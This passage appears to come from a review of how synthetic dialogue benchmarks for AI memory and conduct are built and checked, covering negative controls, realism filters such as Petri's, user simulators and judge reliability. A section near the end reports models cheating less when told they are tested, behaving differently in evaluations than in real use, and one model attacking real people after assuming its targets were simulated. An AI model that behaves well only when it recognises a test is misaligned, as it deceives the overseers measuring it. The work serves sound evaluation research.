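Zhang and colleagues made such versions by changing only the turn that contains the cue, usually by adding a request to the original words. For example, a user who has put a camera case on a luggage rack also asks for a heads-up if they seem to have forgotten about it. The request must not mention trains or getting off, because the cue would then share words with the query. Where an added sentence would sound clumsy, they changed a phrase such as "I need to" to "please remind me to". The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the right reminder.

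| What the items test | Short dialogue, implicit | Short dialogue, explicit | 40,000 tokens, implicit | 40,000 tokens, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten objects and similar risks | 57.4% | 100.0% | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Deadlines | 58.7% | 81.1% | 25.9% | 58.0% |
| The user's own rules | 96.2% | 99.2% | 90.2% | 98.5% |
| Interrupted tasks | 96.4% | 98.2% | 73.2% | 89.3% |

For forgotten objects in short dialogues, implicitness accounts for the whole loss. But GPT-4.1 still missed almost a fifth of deadlines after an explicit request, probably because it also had to keep track of the time. In the other two categories, the request made little difference in short dialogues because the original cues were already close to explicit. A user who puts a task aside says something like "I'll pick it back up after we help him out", and a user with a spending limit says what they must not do.

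The request matters more when the user also asks for something else. In those versions of the interrupted-task items, the score rose from 23.2% to 73.2%.

An explicit request makes the cue explicit and also gives the assistant permission to interrupt, so a model that noticed the risk but considered a reminder presumptuous would also do better. An intermediate version could separate the two effects by having the user state the risk without asking for help, as in "The cello's in the trunk, where I could easily forget it."

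The assistant's reply to the cue can also affect implicitness. In the standard test, this reply is part of the prepared dialogue. When Zhang and colleagues let the model under test write it, the model later gave more of the right reminders. They compare this to how people better remember things they produce themselves. A simpler explanation is that some replies may have stated the risk, for example "Don't forget it when you get out!", which would make the item explicit. InMind's generator had to avoid giving advice at this point for the same reason.

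Developers can also match items by changing the query, as Chen and Wang did with their direct questions and indirect messages, which call for the same memories. An LLM judge read the five stored messages closest to the query and chose one to bring up, or none. With eight stored messages, it picked the right one for 37% of the direct questions and 25% of the indirect messages. With 2,048, the figures were 28% and 15%. Some of the difference between the two kinds of query must come from indirect messages that were too vague, because the team didn't check them for sufficiency.

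### Gaps between items that aren't matched

The best-known comparison in this area is between LoCoMo and LoCoMo-Plus, which are unmatched sets of questions about different facts. A LoCoMo question usually has one correct answer, while a LoCoMo-Plus query may be a remark with many reasonable replies. The judge also applies different criteria to the two sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.78% on LoCoMo and 26.06% on LoCoMo-Plus, a gap of 45.72 points. Li and colleagues attribute the persistent gap across models to the difficulty of preserving and applying implicit constraints, but the differences between the sets may also contribute.

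The gap between Gemini's LoCoMo and LoCoMo-Plus scores depends on which LoCoMo questions are used. It is 52 points for questions about a single fact, on which Gemini scored 77.83%, and 26 points for questions that combine several facts, on which it scored 52.48%. Comparing each LoCoMo-Plus item with an explicit version that changes only the cue would avoid this choice.

Later evidence suggests that the cue is sufficient in most LoCoMo-Plus items. A memory system scored 62.59% on them in September 2026. Unless the judge often accepted poor replies, at most about 37% of the items are impossible to answer under its criteria, which is too few to explain Gemini's score of 26.06%.

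CUE-Mem's 1,401 explicit and 1,273 implicit questions are only partly matched, because they cover the same four tasks and have a similar number of supporting clues but aren't pairs. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B read the full histories as text, it scored 76.9% on the explicit questions and 38.3% on the implicit ones. When it read only a clean text statement of the relevant evidence, it scored 85.0% and 80.8%. Giving the model the evidence therefore cuts the gap from 38.6 points to about four, which suggests that most of the gap comes from finding or recognising that evidence.

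### Negative controls

A model can score well on all these tests by warning people constantly. TriggerBench can detect this with its 289 *negative controls*, versions of its items in which the right response is to say nothing about the cue. For forgotten objects and software, Zhang and colleagues insert a turn in which someone has already dealt with the problem. In one item, a user who has been sharing their screen with a client stops sharing it before opening their bank account. In the controls for the user's own rules, the rules allow the action, as with the $30 order.

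The last row of the table is calculated for an imaginary model that always gives the expected reminder, whether or not the problem still exists.

| Model | Ordinary items | Items with a distracting request | Negative controls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 74.9% |
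| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% | 83.2% |
| Always gives the reminder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 77.2% |

Only GPT-5.2 with medium or high reasoning effort beats the imaginary model overall. The overall score is too lenient because fewer than a quarter of the items are controls. If ordinary items and controls counted equally, the Qwen model would lead with about 78%, and GPT-5.2 at high effort would drop to 71%, slightly below GPT-4o. This comparison is also imperfect because the items about deadlines and interrupted tasks have no controls.

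The system prompt probably contributes to the false alarms. It contains the statement that a heads-up is better than letting the user forget, so a model that warns too often may partly be following instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested stronger instructions on a sample of 260 items. When they told GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty, its score on the controls rose from 41.7% to 55.0%, but its score on the items with a distracting request fell from 92% to 57%. GPT-4o had the opposite problem, so they told it to be "hyper-vigilant". Its rate of correct reminders on ordinary items rose from 60% to 88%, but its score on the controls fell from 88.3% to 53.3%. Neither model got much better at distinguishing active risks from resolved ones.

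Explicit requests can have a similar drawback. When the user had asked for a warning about a possible forgotten object, GPT-4.1 stayed quiet in 73.2% of the controls, compared with 82.4% without the request.

Controls also reveal a weakness of memory systems that ordinary items can't. GPT-4.1 handled 76.8% of the controls correctly when it read the whole dialogue, but only 54.7–62.6% with retrieval or a dedicated memory system. A likely reason is that these systems sometimes deliver the cue without the later turn that resolves it, such as the turn about the cello without the one about the driver who has already mentioned it.

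A control needs its own sufficiency check, because silence may not be the only reasonable response. Zhang and colleagues run their open-book test on the controls, but in the cello item, the cello is still in the trunk after the driver's reminder. A considerate friend might well mention it again on arrival, and the judge would count that as a false alarm. The screen-sharing item is a better control because the user has removed the risk.

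InMind has no negative controls, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a system tuned to it could learn to warn too often without losing points. Such controls would be easy to write. For example, the user with the nut allergy could ask for a nut-free recipe, or the cat owner could mention that the cat now lives with a relative before asking about lilies.

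## Checking that the dialogue is plausible

A dialogue can be implausible even if its query depends on the cue, leaks nothing and has a clear answer. The wording or the situation may be unrealistic, or the item may not fit the rest of the history.

Wording fails the plausibility check when people wouldn't phrase things that way. In *DialogueForge*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one model play a chatbot's user and another play the chatbot, then asked an LLM judge to spot the imitation. In their sample verdict, the judge objects to a user message that reads like a list of questions "too perfectly organized and comprehensive for a natural human conversation".

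A dialogue can describe an unbelievable situation even if every sentence sounds right. In *ToolWeave*, Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) generate dialogues for training assistants to use software tools. They point out that older generators may link two tools only because both have a field called "ticket_id". In the resulting dialogue, the user opens a support ticket and then uses its number to cancel a cinema booking.

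If InMind's cat owner appears in a history where the user has said they have no pets, the dialogue is inconsistent, even though owning a cat and asking about lilies are both ordinary. A system that relied on the earlier statement would have good reason not to warn that lilies are poisonous to cats, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

A reviewer can often notice bad wording in a single message, but has to read the whole exchange to notice an unbelievable situation, and two contradictory statements may be dozens of sessions apart. A single naturalness score is therefore unlikely to cover all three problems.

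### Rubric scores and human ratings

Khandelwal and colleagues use a typical rubric. GPT-5-mini rates 200 dialogues from each of three synthetic datasets on four scales of 1 to 5: naturalness (how human-like the conversation is), coherence (its logical flow and relevance), helpfulness and accuracy. Helpfulness and accuracy concern the assistant's replies and are weak measures of plausibility. The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis of invented tool names, values and results.

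| Dataset | Naturalness | Coherence | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Dialogues with nothing invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolWeave | 4.38 | 4.12 | 3.89 | 4.38 | 80.0% |
| ToolFlow | 3.95 | 2.94 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 16.5% |
| ToolDial | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.00 | 3.82 | 46.5% |

ToolFlow scores more than half a point higher than ToolDial on naturalness, although its dialogues tend to loop and only a sixth contain nothing invented. The judge seems to have scored naturalness mainly on wording. It may also have favoured its own style, since GPT-5-mini wrote the ToolFlow dialogues and one version of ToolWeave's, while GPT-4o wrote ToolDial's. Because all three datasets are synthetic, the table doesn't show what a real conversation would score.

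A judge model can also check messages while the dialogue is being generated. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) simulates chatbot users in six languages, giving the generator a scene, a persona and often an emotional state. Early dialogues generated without an emotional state were overwhelmingly excited and happy. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks whether each user message is natural and suits the scene, persona and language. It also decides whether the conversation should end. If a message fails the check, the generator rewrites it using the judge's feedback, with up to ten attempts for an opening message and five for later ones. Five attempts were enough more than 90% of the time, but the process took up to four times as many model calls.

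The loop still let through dialogues in which the simulated user switched language or began answering as if it were the chatbot. A second filter, run by GPT-4.1, removed 6.44% of the 38,400 dialogues for such faults.

Mendonça and colleagues also asked language professionals to rate how human-like the simulated users were in 100 dialogues per language. Even counting only the lowest rating for each dialogue, 98% received a 4 or 5. Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Alpha can be low when nearly every score is a 4 or 5, which makes this result less concerning, but the ratings still can't be used to distinguish good dialogues from slightly worse ones.

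Dialogues can also get high ratings despite visible traces of the prompt. In one published dialogue, the scene specifies that the person is sad, and the simulated user writes with a pause for effect that few people would type to a chatbot: "It's just... a little disheartening, honestly."

Short samples may also make a generator look better than it is. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) had 38 people assess dialogues from simulations for professional training. The model-written replies became less natural as the conversation went on, while the human-written ones improved. Zhu and colleagues, who capped their dialogues at 6 or 12 turns, also found that quality fell with length. Background histories in memory benchmarks are far longer, so ratings of the first few turns are weak evidence about the rest.

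### Filtering out facts that contradict the persona

Li and colleagues have a language model discard any new fact that contradicts the persona in InMind's background history, as with the cat owner without pets. This filter and the expert review together reduced 300 candidates to 113, but the published figures don't show how many of the 187 rejections were due to contradictions.

The check is manageable because all the tasks share one history, and Li and colleagues insert one fact at a time. Each fact must be consistent with the history but need not be consistent with the other facts, so the user can own a cat in one task and be severely allergic to cats in the next. If all 125 facts belonged to a single user, there would also be 7,750 pairs of facts to compare (125 × 124 / 2).

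A filter for contradictions leaves in facts that are merely odd. Suppose the user has discussed restaurants and baking in several sessions and mentions a serious nut allergy only in the ninth. Nothing in the history rules out the allergy, but a real person would probably have brought it up sooner. The sessions after the cue have the same problem, since a fixed history can't be changed to include the user checking labels or avoiding a bakery. CUE-Mem's method of writing the history from a profile should produce fewer of these omissions, because the profile includes the allergy from the start.

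### How generated messages differ from real ones

A stronger test of plausibility is to compare a generated message with what a real person wrote at the same point. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built a set of 100,000 such pairs from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with a chatbot, typically GPT-3.5. A *simulator*, the model that plays the user, received the person's first message and the chatbot's reply, and had to either write the person's next message or indicate that the person would have stopped there.

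For the main experiment, nine models wrote replies for 2,000 English conversations under 46 different prompts, which gave 828,000 simulated messages. Ivey and colleagues compared them with the real messages on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style, including length, punctuation, parts of speech, sentiment and politeness. For a measure with a single value per message, such as length, the similarity is the correlation between the real values $h_i$ and the simulated values $s_i$:

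$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

This correlation measures whether the simulator writes more where people write more, but not whether its messages are too long overall. A simulator whose messages were always three times as long as the real ones would get a perfect correlation of 1, even though its output would look unrealistic. The correlation could therefore miss the excess length of MemArena's synthetic messages.

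The match was weak overall, though the simulators did best on meaning and worst on grammar. The prompt mattered more than which model played the user, which made little difference. The best prompt told the model directly to respond like a human. The worst was one of the prompts that used tricks such as jailbreaks to try to override the model's polite, long-winded style. Results in Chinese and Russian were similar.

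Ivey and colleagues also had 12 people do the simulators' task, for a total of 1,273 messages. These people matched the original writers better than the simulators did on grammar, but no better on vocabulary, meaning or style. Much of the weak match must therefore come from the difficulty of predicting what a stranger will type next. A low correlation with the original messages doesn't show that the simulated ones are implausible.

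The simulators differed most clearly from people in when they stopped. They carried on in 87.1% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the model, although most WildChat conversations end within three turns. All nine scored worse at predicting whether a conversation would end than a baseline that stopped at random half the time, while the human participants scored better than the baseline. So a generated conversation tends to continue after a real user would have left, which may be why MEDAL needs a judge to end its dialogues.

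These simulators date from 2024, and newer models may do better. In the version of the study published in July 2026, Ivey and colleagues add that models simulate only a narrow range of human dialogue, because they are more accurate at simulating people who write like a model. A benchmark with simulated users would under-represent everyone else, including people who type in fragments.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares newer models, such as GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5, with professional script writers. The writers wrote both sides of 800 everyday conversations, such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. These conversations average about 11 turns and make up the UPHELD benchmark. At each point, a model read the conversation so far and wrote its own next turn. Five annotators then compared this with the writer's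 turn, without knowing where either came from. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and judged whether the model's turn was a reasonable continuation. This last question was yes-or-no because annotators in pilot studies couldn't consistently rank one reasonable turn above another.

A model's turn can be judged reasonable and still not resemble what a person wrote. In one published example, a user with a broken printer asks how to check whether it is the default. The script writer's reply names the right menu on Windows and on a Mac. The model's reply gives full instructions for both, offers more steps and asks whether the user has tried restarting. The annotator called this a reasonable continuation in a different style. In another case, a model answered someone shopping for a car with six numbered questions, which the annotator found unreasonable.

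To check the annotators, Subasic and colleagues included random turns, which scored lowest, and GPT-4o's paraphrases of the writers' own turns, which scored highest. The paraphrases' scores suggest that a model's wording bothers annotators less than the content and length of its turns. But writers scripted UPHELD's conversations, and proofreaders removed or revised inconsistent and repetitive ones. The benchmark therefore measures how far dialogue is from good script writing, which differs somewhat from ordinary chat.

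### Whether a naturalness score tracks these differences

The evidence on LLM judges conflicts. Subasic and colleagues found that individual judges without the human turn for reference did not reliably predict the annotators' ratings, and neither did older formulas for text similarity. Combining several judges with other signals improved the correlation with human ratings by about 30%. But in the role-play study, Lu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgments agreed strongly with people's, both when it chose between two versions and when it rated replies after seeing six examples. Its judgments also confirmed that the gap between human and model replies widened over the conversation.

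Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Choosing between a human and a model version of the same role-play is easier than scoring a single turn on its own, especially late in a conversation, when the model's replies have got worse. Most benchmark developers ask for the harder judgement because they have no human versions of their items for comparison.

Even an accurate judge that scores one dialogue at a time would miss differences that appear only across a whole set, such as those in MemArena. A naturalness score helps developers remove role reversals and stilted phrasing. To find the other differences, they need to compare the set with a collection of real conversations, such as WildChat, on message length, the rate of questions and where conversations end.

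### Why realism matters more in tests of conduct

A model that recognises a memory test might do slightly better, since it could start looking for a hidden connection, but it still has to find the cue. Tests of conduct, which measure whether a model deceives users, takes forbidden shortcuts or ignores a restriction, are more vulnerable to recognition. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass them.

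The effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a single, rather obvious trap and a few days' work.

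That line revealed both that the dialogue was a test and what the test measured, and these can affect behaviour differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas one would expect them to do better if they behaved well because they were being tested. The gap was largest for the models whose output most often misidentified what the test was about. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective and naming the wrong one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions.

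An unrealistic test can make a model look better or worse than it is. At worst, a model that believes its situation is simulated can do damage. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a security test, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

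Models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test covered by the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

It is less clear how much this changes the model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic examined the model's internals during its own audits and scored 43% of transcripts as showing test awareness linked to a concrete choice. Anthropic published little about whether, or how much, that awareness made the choices better or worse.

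### The realism filter in Petri

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, tests a model's conduct in generated conversations. A researcher writes a *seed instruction* that describes a scenario. An *auditor* model then simulates the user and the environment, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

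Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a model with a prompt that describes what to look for. It checks the auditor's next turn before the target model sees it. If the turn seems too implausible, the classifier flags it and the auditor has to rewrite it. The classifier should not flag cues that the scenario needs. For example, the auditor has to provide confidential information to test whether a model misuses it. Avoidable cues include implausible user behaviour, tools that return inconsistent results and obviously planted temptations. The boundary between necessary and avoidable cues isn't always clear, and the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little.

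The filter is off by default, according to the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. When a researcher turns it on, an auditor's turn needs a realism score of at least 0.6, unless the researcher sets a different threshold. Two studies that both used Petri may therefore have tested models under quite different conditions, so researchers should report the setting with any published result.

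Anthropic tested the classifier and a set of rewritten seed instructions on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. The rewritten seeds had specific names and places and more background, and they placed temptations later and less conspicuously. For Claude models, the median drop in recognition was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new seeds alone and 47.3% with both. These drops are relative, so a model that had recognised 40% of the tests would still recognise about 21% with both measures. The combined drop is close to the 51% expected if the two worked independently, which suggests that they mostly remove different cues.

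The measurements count only cases where the target model stated that it was in a test. Anthropic expects unstated recognition to fall as well but has no firm evidence of how much. The filter could also have taught the auditor to avoid the signs that models comment on while leaving subtler ones in place.

More realism also made some results harder to interpret. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several showed less unprompted initiative, meaning drastic action that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought the likely reason was that some models had missed or ignored the temptation, which was now buried in mundane material. As with a cue that is too well hidden, a low score could then be mistaken for good conduct. A conduct test therefore needs its own sufficiency check, to establish that the target model detected the opportunity.

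Filtering can't give the auditor information it lacks, such as what a company's real system prompt looks like. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* describes a component called Dish, which runs the target model with its actual system prompt and surrounding software. Petri 3.0 also connects to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one behaviour in depth, while Petri covers many.

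Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme found that tests were more realistic when the auditor was given real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They measured this with the *realism win rate*, which is how often a judge picks the test over a real transcript as the more realistic of the two. The rate would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. In tests for cheating on tasks, the real material raised it from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing how often the models cheated.

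### Natural to people, recognisable to a model

A generated dialogue can satisfy every human reviewer and still be easy to recognise, because small differences add up. Suppose 15% of real messages contain a question, compared with 60% of generated ones. If a single message is equally likely to be real or generated, the best guess based on questions alone is right 72.5% of the time. With 20 independent messages from the same source, guessing "generated" when seven or more contain a question is right about 99% of the time. Each message is natural on its own, and a person reading for sense is unlikely to count questions, but a model could pick up this pattern along with many others.

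Reviewers can also make dialogues less plausible by rejecting what real people do. MEDAL's opening messages deliberately skip greetings, and its judge ends conversations that become redundant. UPHELD's editors removed repetition. Real users greet chatbots, repeat themselves, contradict themselves and leave without saying goodbye. Someone who said in March that they had no pets may have a cat by May, and a filter for contradictions would discard that item. The exam user might type only "that new show any good??", and a reviewer might reject it as too vague.

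A developer can check whether a plausibility filter rejects realistic messages by mixing real ones into the material under review and counting how many fail. Subasic and colleagues' paraphrases and random turns are a control of this kind for annotators, and a developer could do the same for an LLM judge or for Petri's threshold of 0.6. If a fifth of real messages scored below the threshold, the filter would be removing normal human behaviour along with the generator's mistakes, and a stricter setting could make the dialogues easier to recognise.

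## How reliable model and human reviewers are

The checks described so far discarded about 55% of CUE-Mem's initial samples and 89% of the candidates that models extracted for InMind. They discarded only 7% of TriggerBench's blueprints, but Zhang and colleagues tried to repair faulty items before discarding them.

A high rejection rate doesn't show that the remaining items are good. Suppose 55% of the candidates are flawed and two reviewers each reject 55% of them. If one rejects exactly the flawed items and the other rejects items at random, the first keeps no flawed items, while about 55% of what the second keeps is still flawed. The rate also depends on the filter's purpose. Most of InMind's rejected candidates were too similar to their cues, and some of them might have suited a benchmark with another purpose.

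The samples that a later check removes are more informative, because they show what the earlier checks missed. Human reviewers rejected 22.1% of the CUE-Mem samples that had passed every automatic check. Twelve annotators spent about 550 hours on this review.

### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree on most items even if neither reads them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this kind of agreement:

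$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each accepted the same number of items but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 dialogues. Both accept 80, both reject 8, and they disagree on the other 12, of which each accepts six. They agree on 88% of the dialogues. Each accepts 86 and rejects 14, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.86^2+0.14^2$, or about 0.76, and kappa is only about 0.50. If they had both accepted 44 and both rejected 44, with the other 12 still evenly split, they would also have agreed on 88%, but kappa would have been 0.76.

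Kappa also changes with the choice of labels. In *A-TMA* (2026), a study of failures in long-term memory, a person checked an LLM judge's verdicts on 100 answers. With three labels (correct, partially correct and incorrect), the person and the judge agreed on 80% of the answers and kappa was 0.70. Merging the first two labels in the same verdicts raised agreement to 93% and kappa to 0.85.

For CUE-Mem, three annotators assessed each sample for natural dialogue, coherence between the media and validity of the evidence. Hu and colleagues kept the samples that all three approved and sent disagreements to an expert. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, averaged 0.73 across the three questions. The average doesn't show whether the annotators agreed less about the evidence than about the other two questions. Agreement about the evidence matters most when a cue is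 a faint sound or an object at the edge of a photo.

Wang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 for one part of UC-Bench, their benchmark of conflicting user requests, and 0.76 for another. Both figures come from an early stage, when two annotators labelled real conversations, and don't measure agreement on the conflicts UC-Bench was built to test. In the part with the kappa of 0.87, the annotators found no message they could reliably call an implicit conflict. Annotators then wrote the conflicts themselves, and three evaluators voted on whether each new message was natural and fitted its intended label. All three agreed on about 88% of the messages, but they were approving a proposed label, which is easier than choosing one.

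Better evidence comes from UC-Data, a training set that the same team generated with a language model. Two reviewers independently labelled 100 items, 34 of which were meant to be implicit conflicts. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.91, and their labels matched the intended ones for 93% and 95% of the items. People can therefore recognise such conflicts consistently, at least when a model has written them.

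### How flawed items survive accurate reviewers

Even a fairly accurate reviewer lets many flawed items through when most of the candidates are flawed. Let $f$ be the share of candidates that are flawed, $a$ the probability that the reviewer accepts a flawed one and $b$ the probability that the reviewer accepts a sound one. The share of accepted items that are flawed is then

$$\frac{f\,a}{f\,a+(1-f)\,b}$$

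Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidates are flawed, and a reviewer correctly judges 90% of the flawed ones and 90% of the sound ones. The reviewer accepts 70 flawed candidates and 270 sound ones, so about 21% of the accepted candidates are flawed. A 70% flaw rate is plausible, since InMind's later checks rejected 62% of the candidates that had passed the similarity filter.

A second reviewer can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. The table assumes that each reviewer is right 90% of the time and that an item stays only if both accept it.

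| Review of 1,000 candidates | Flawed items accepted | Sound items accepted | Share of accepted items that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 7 | 243 | 3% |
| Two reviewers who share half of their errors | 35 | 255 | 12% |
| Two reviewers with identical errors | 70 | 270 | 21% |

Kappa can't reveal this problem, because reviewers who make identical errors agree on everything and have a kappa of 1. Two runs of the same model with the same prompt are probably close to the last row. A person and a model, or models from different developers, are more likely to make different mistakes, though they may still share some.

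Improving the generator can help as much as adding an independent reviewer. If only 200 of the 1,000 candidates were flawed, a single reviewer with 90% accuracy would accept 20 flawed items and 720 sound ones, so again about 3% of the accepted items would be flawed.

### How accurate LLM judges are

A judge's accuracy depends on what it has to decide. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated customer-service dialogues in which the assistant sometimes breaks a company rule. They used three LLM judges during production and had a human expert check 100 verdicts from each. The expert agreed with 97% of verdicts on whether a rewritten reply changed the assistant's behaviour, and with 95% on whether each turn followed the assistant's instructions. Agreement was only 84% (95% CI 76–90%) for the judge that decided whether a rewritten reply broke the original rule.

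The lower figure matters because Yang and colleagues wanted violations that were hard to detect, so they kept a rewritten reply only if this judge did not flag it as a violation. Some of the replies it passed may have been acceptable. The more accurate judge confirmed that the behaviour had changed, but that doesn't necessarily break a rule.

High accuracy can also mislead when nearly all items belong to one class. If 95 of 100 turns follow the rules, a judge that approves everything is right 95% of the time and catches no violations. Yang and colleagues report accuracy because their classes were so unbalanced that a few disagreements would have lowered kappa sharply. Reporting separate error rates for good and bad items would avoid both problems and supply the two rates that the formula above requires.

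The paper reports similar figures for the models tested on the finished benchmark. In the healthcare dialogues, GPT-5 handled 92.9% of the compliant turns correctly but detected only 77.7% of the violations. The corresponding rates were 90.4% and 57.0% for GPT-4o, and 92.4% and 94.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rates for compliant turns would be higher if the judge hadn't also had to name the rule that applied. With GPT-5's rates, about 36% of the accepted items in the earlier example would be flawed, compared with 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. The violations were designed to be difficult, so either model might do better on ordinary generator mistakes.

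Longer dialogues give a judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that assesses 95% of turns correctly, with independent errors, would get every turn right in 42% of 17-turn conversations. The best model got every turn right in 57% of the healthcare dialogues, which average about 17 turns.

GPT-5 tended to be too strict with compliant turns and too lenient with violations. In one dialogue, a caller wanted to cancel an insurance policy "effective today", and the assistant recorded that day's date, as the rule required. GPT-5 called the date arbitrary. In another, a caller reported a damaged wheelchair. The rule was to transfer such callers "to a human agent or claims workflow", but the assistant itself began to take down the claim, and GPT-5 accepted this. The answer key counts it as a violation because the assistant didn't transfer the caller, though GPT-5's reading of the rule is defensible.

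Smaller models can be extremely strict or lenient. *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (Jaldi, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them as judges of data science exam questions written by larger models. Human experts rated between 49% and 96% of the questions as high quality, depending on the prompt and on which model wrote them. DeepSeek R1 accepted 81–99% and Gemma 3 accepted 9–26%. Phi-4 mini never accepted more than 3%, so using it as a filter would remove almost every question.

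When most items are good, a model reviewer can have high accuracy just by accepting nearly everything. Mistral Small, which seemed to be among the best judges, accepted 99% of the questions that GPT-4 wrote from one of the prompts, and its accuracy was 86%. The experts had accepted 87% of the same questions, so a program that accepted every question would have had an accuracy of 87%. A developer who wants to use a model as a reviewer should therefore first test it on a sample that contains plenty of known bad items.

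### Whether a reviewer should know the intended answer

Telling a judge what the generator was trying to do makes its task easier. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges on pairs of generated conversations about the same document. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant makes a single planted mistake, such as inventing an answer that isn't in the document. The judges must identify the worse conversation, the turn that contains the mistake and the kind of mistake. The *verifier*, the model that checks the pairs beforehand, is given all three answers and only has to confirm them.

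The verifier checks each pair in three steps:

1. It reads the plan for the two conversations and looks for contradictions. This reduced 1,200 pairs to 1,194.
2. It checks that the finished conversations follow the plan, with the planted mistake in the right turn and no others. This left 1,031.
3. It lists every factual claim and looks for support in the document, except in the turn with the planted mistake. This left 821.

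Tang and colleagues argue that confirming a stated mistake is much easier than finding an unknown one. This seems right, but the method still let many doubtful pairs through. They set aside the pairs on which all the tested judges gave the same verdict, then labelled a random 120 of the remaining 703 themselves. They found that 17 of the 120 (14%, 95% CI 9–22%) had a wrong or ambiguous label.

Most of the 17 were among the pairs that the tested judges found hardest. Tang and colleagues therefore removed the hardest 5% from the published benchmark. When they trained a small model on the easiest 60% of pairs, it scored more than twice as high as when they trained it on the hardest 20%. Bad labels probably explain part of the difference, although difficult examples may also be harder for a small model to learn from.

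Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence for giving a verifier extra information. For each conflict in UC-Data, their generator recorded the user's earlier requirement and the new one meant to clash with it. The verifier checked whether the two clashed and whether the user's new message expressed the clash. It then compared the message with all the other requirements in the conversation. This removed 388 of 3,192 samples, and a minimum confidence score removed another 317.

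When the verifier instead judged only the finished dialogue, a model trained on the resulting data detected 24% of the implicit conflicts, down from 84%. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, fell from 81% to 59%. The experiment measured how useful the data was for training, not how often the verifier was right, but the large drop suggests that the verifier kept many bad labels or discarded many real conflicts when it saw only the dialogue.

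A reviewer who knows the intended answer may accept it too easily. For example, someone who has just read that an exam makes a TV series a bad idea will see the connection at once, even if a reader of the dialogue alone would miss it. The intended answer is most useful for checking whether the generator followed its instructions, such as putting the planted mistake in the fourth turn. To check whether the intended answer is right, reviewers should answer the query themselves before they see that answer.

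### Errors by people and in answer keys

Human reviewers can also trust a reference answer too much. In an example from the LoCoMo-Plus paper, a character, Melanie, says she ran a charity race "last Saturday", but LoCoMo's reference answer is the Sunday before 25 May 2023. A model under test answered that the race was on a Saturday, and two people marked this wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the LLM judge, marked it correct and explained that the reference answer contradicted the dialogue.

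Across the whole comparison, the two people had an agreement score of 0.90 with each other but only 0.80 and 0.82 with the judge. This would normally count against the judge, but the example suggests that the people may have agreed partly because they followed the same faulty key. Li and colleagues don't show how often this happened. They also compared the scores that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave to the same answers from six models. The scores differed by 0.7 to 3.3 points and ranked the models in the same order, though differences of this size could change the ranking of models with closer scores.

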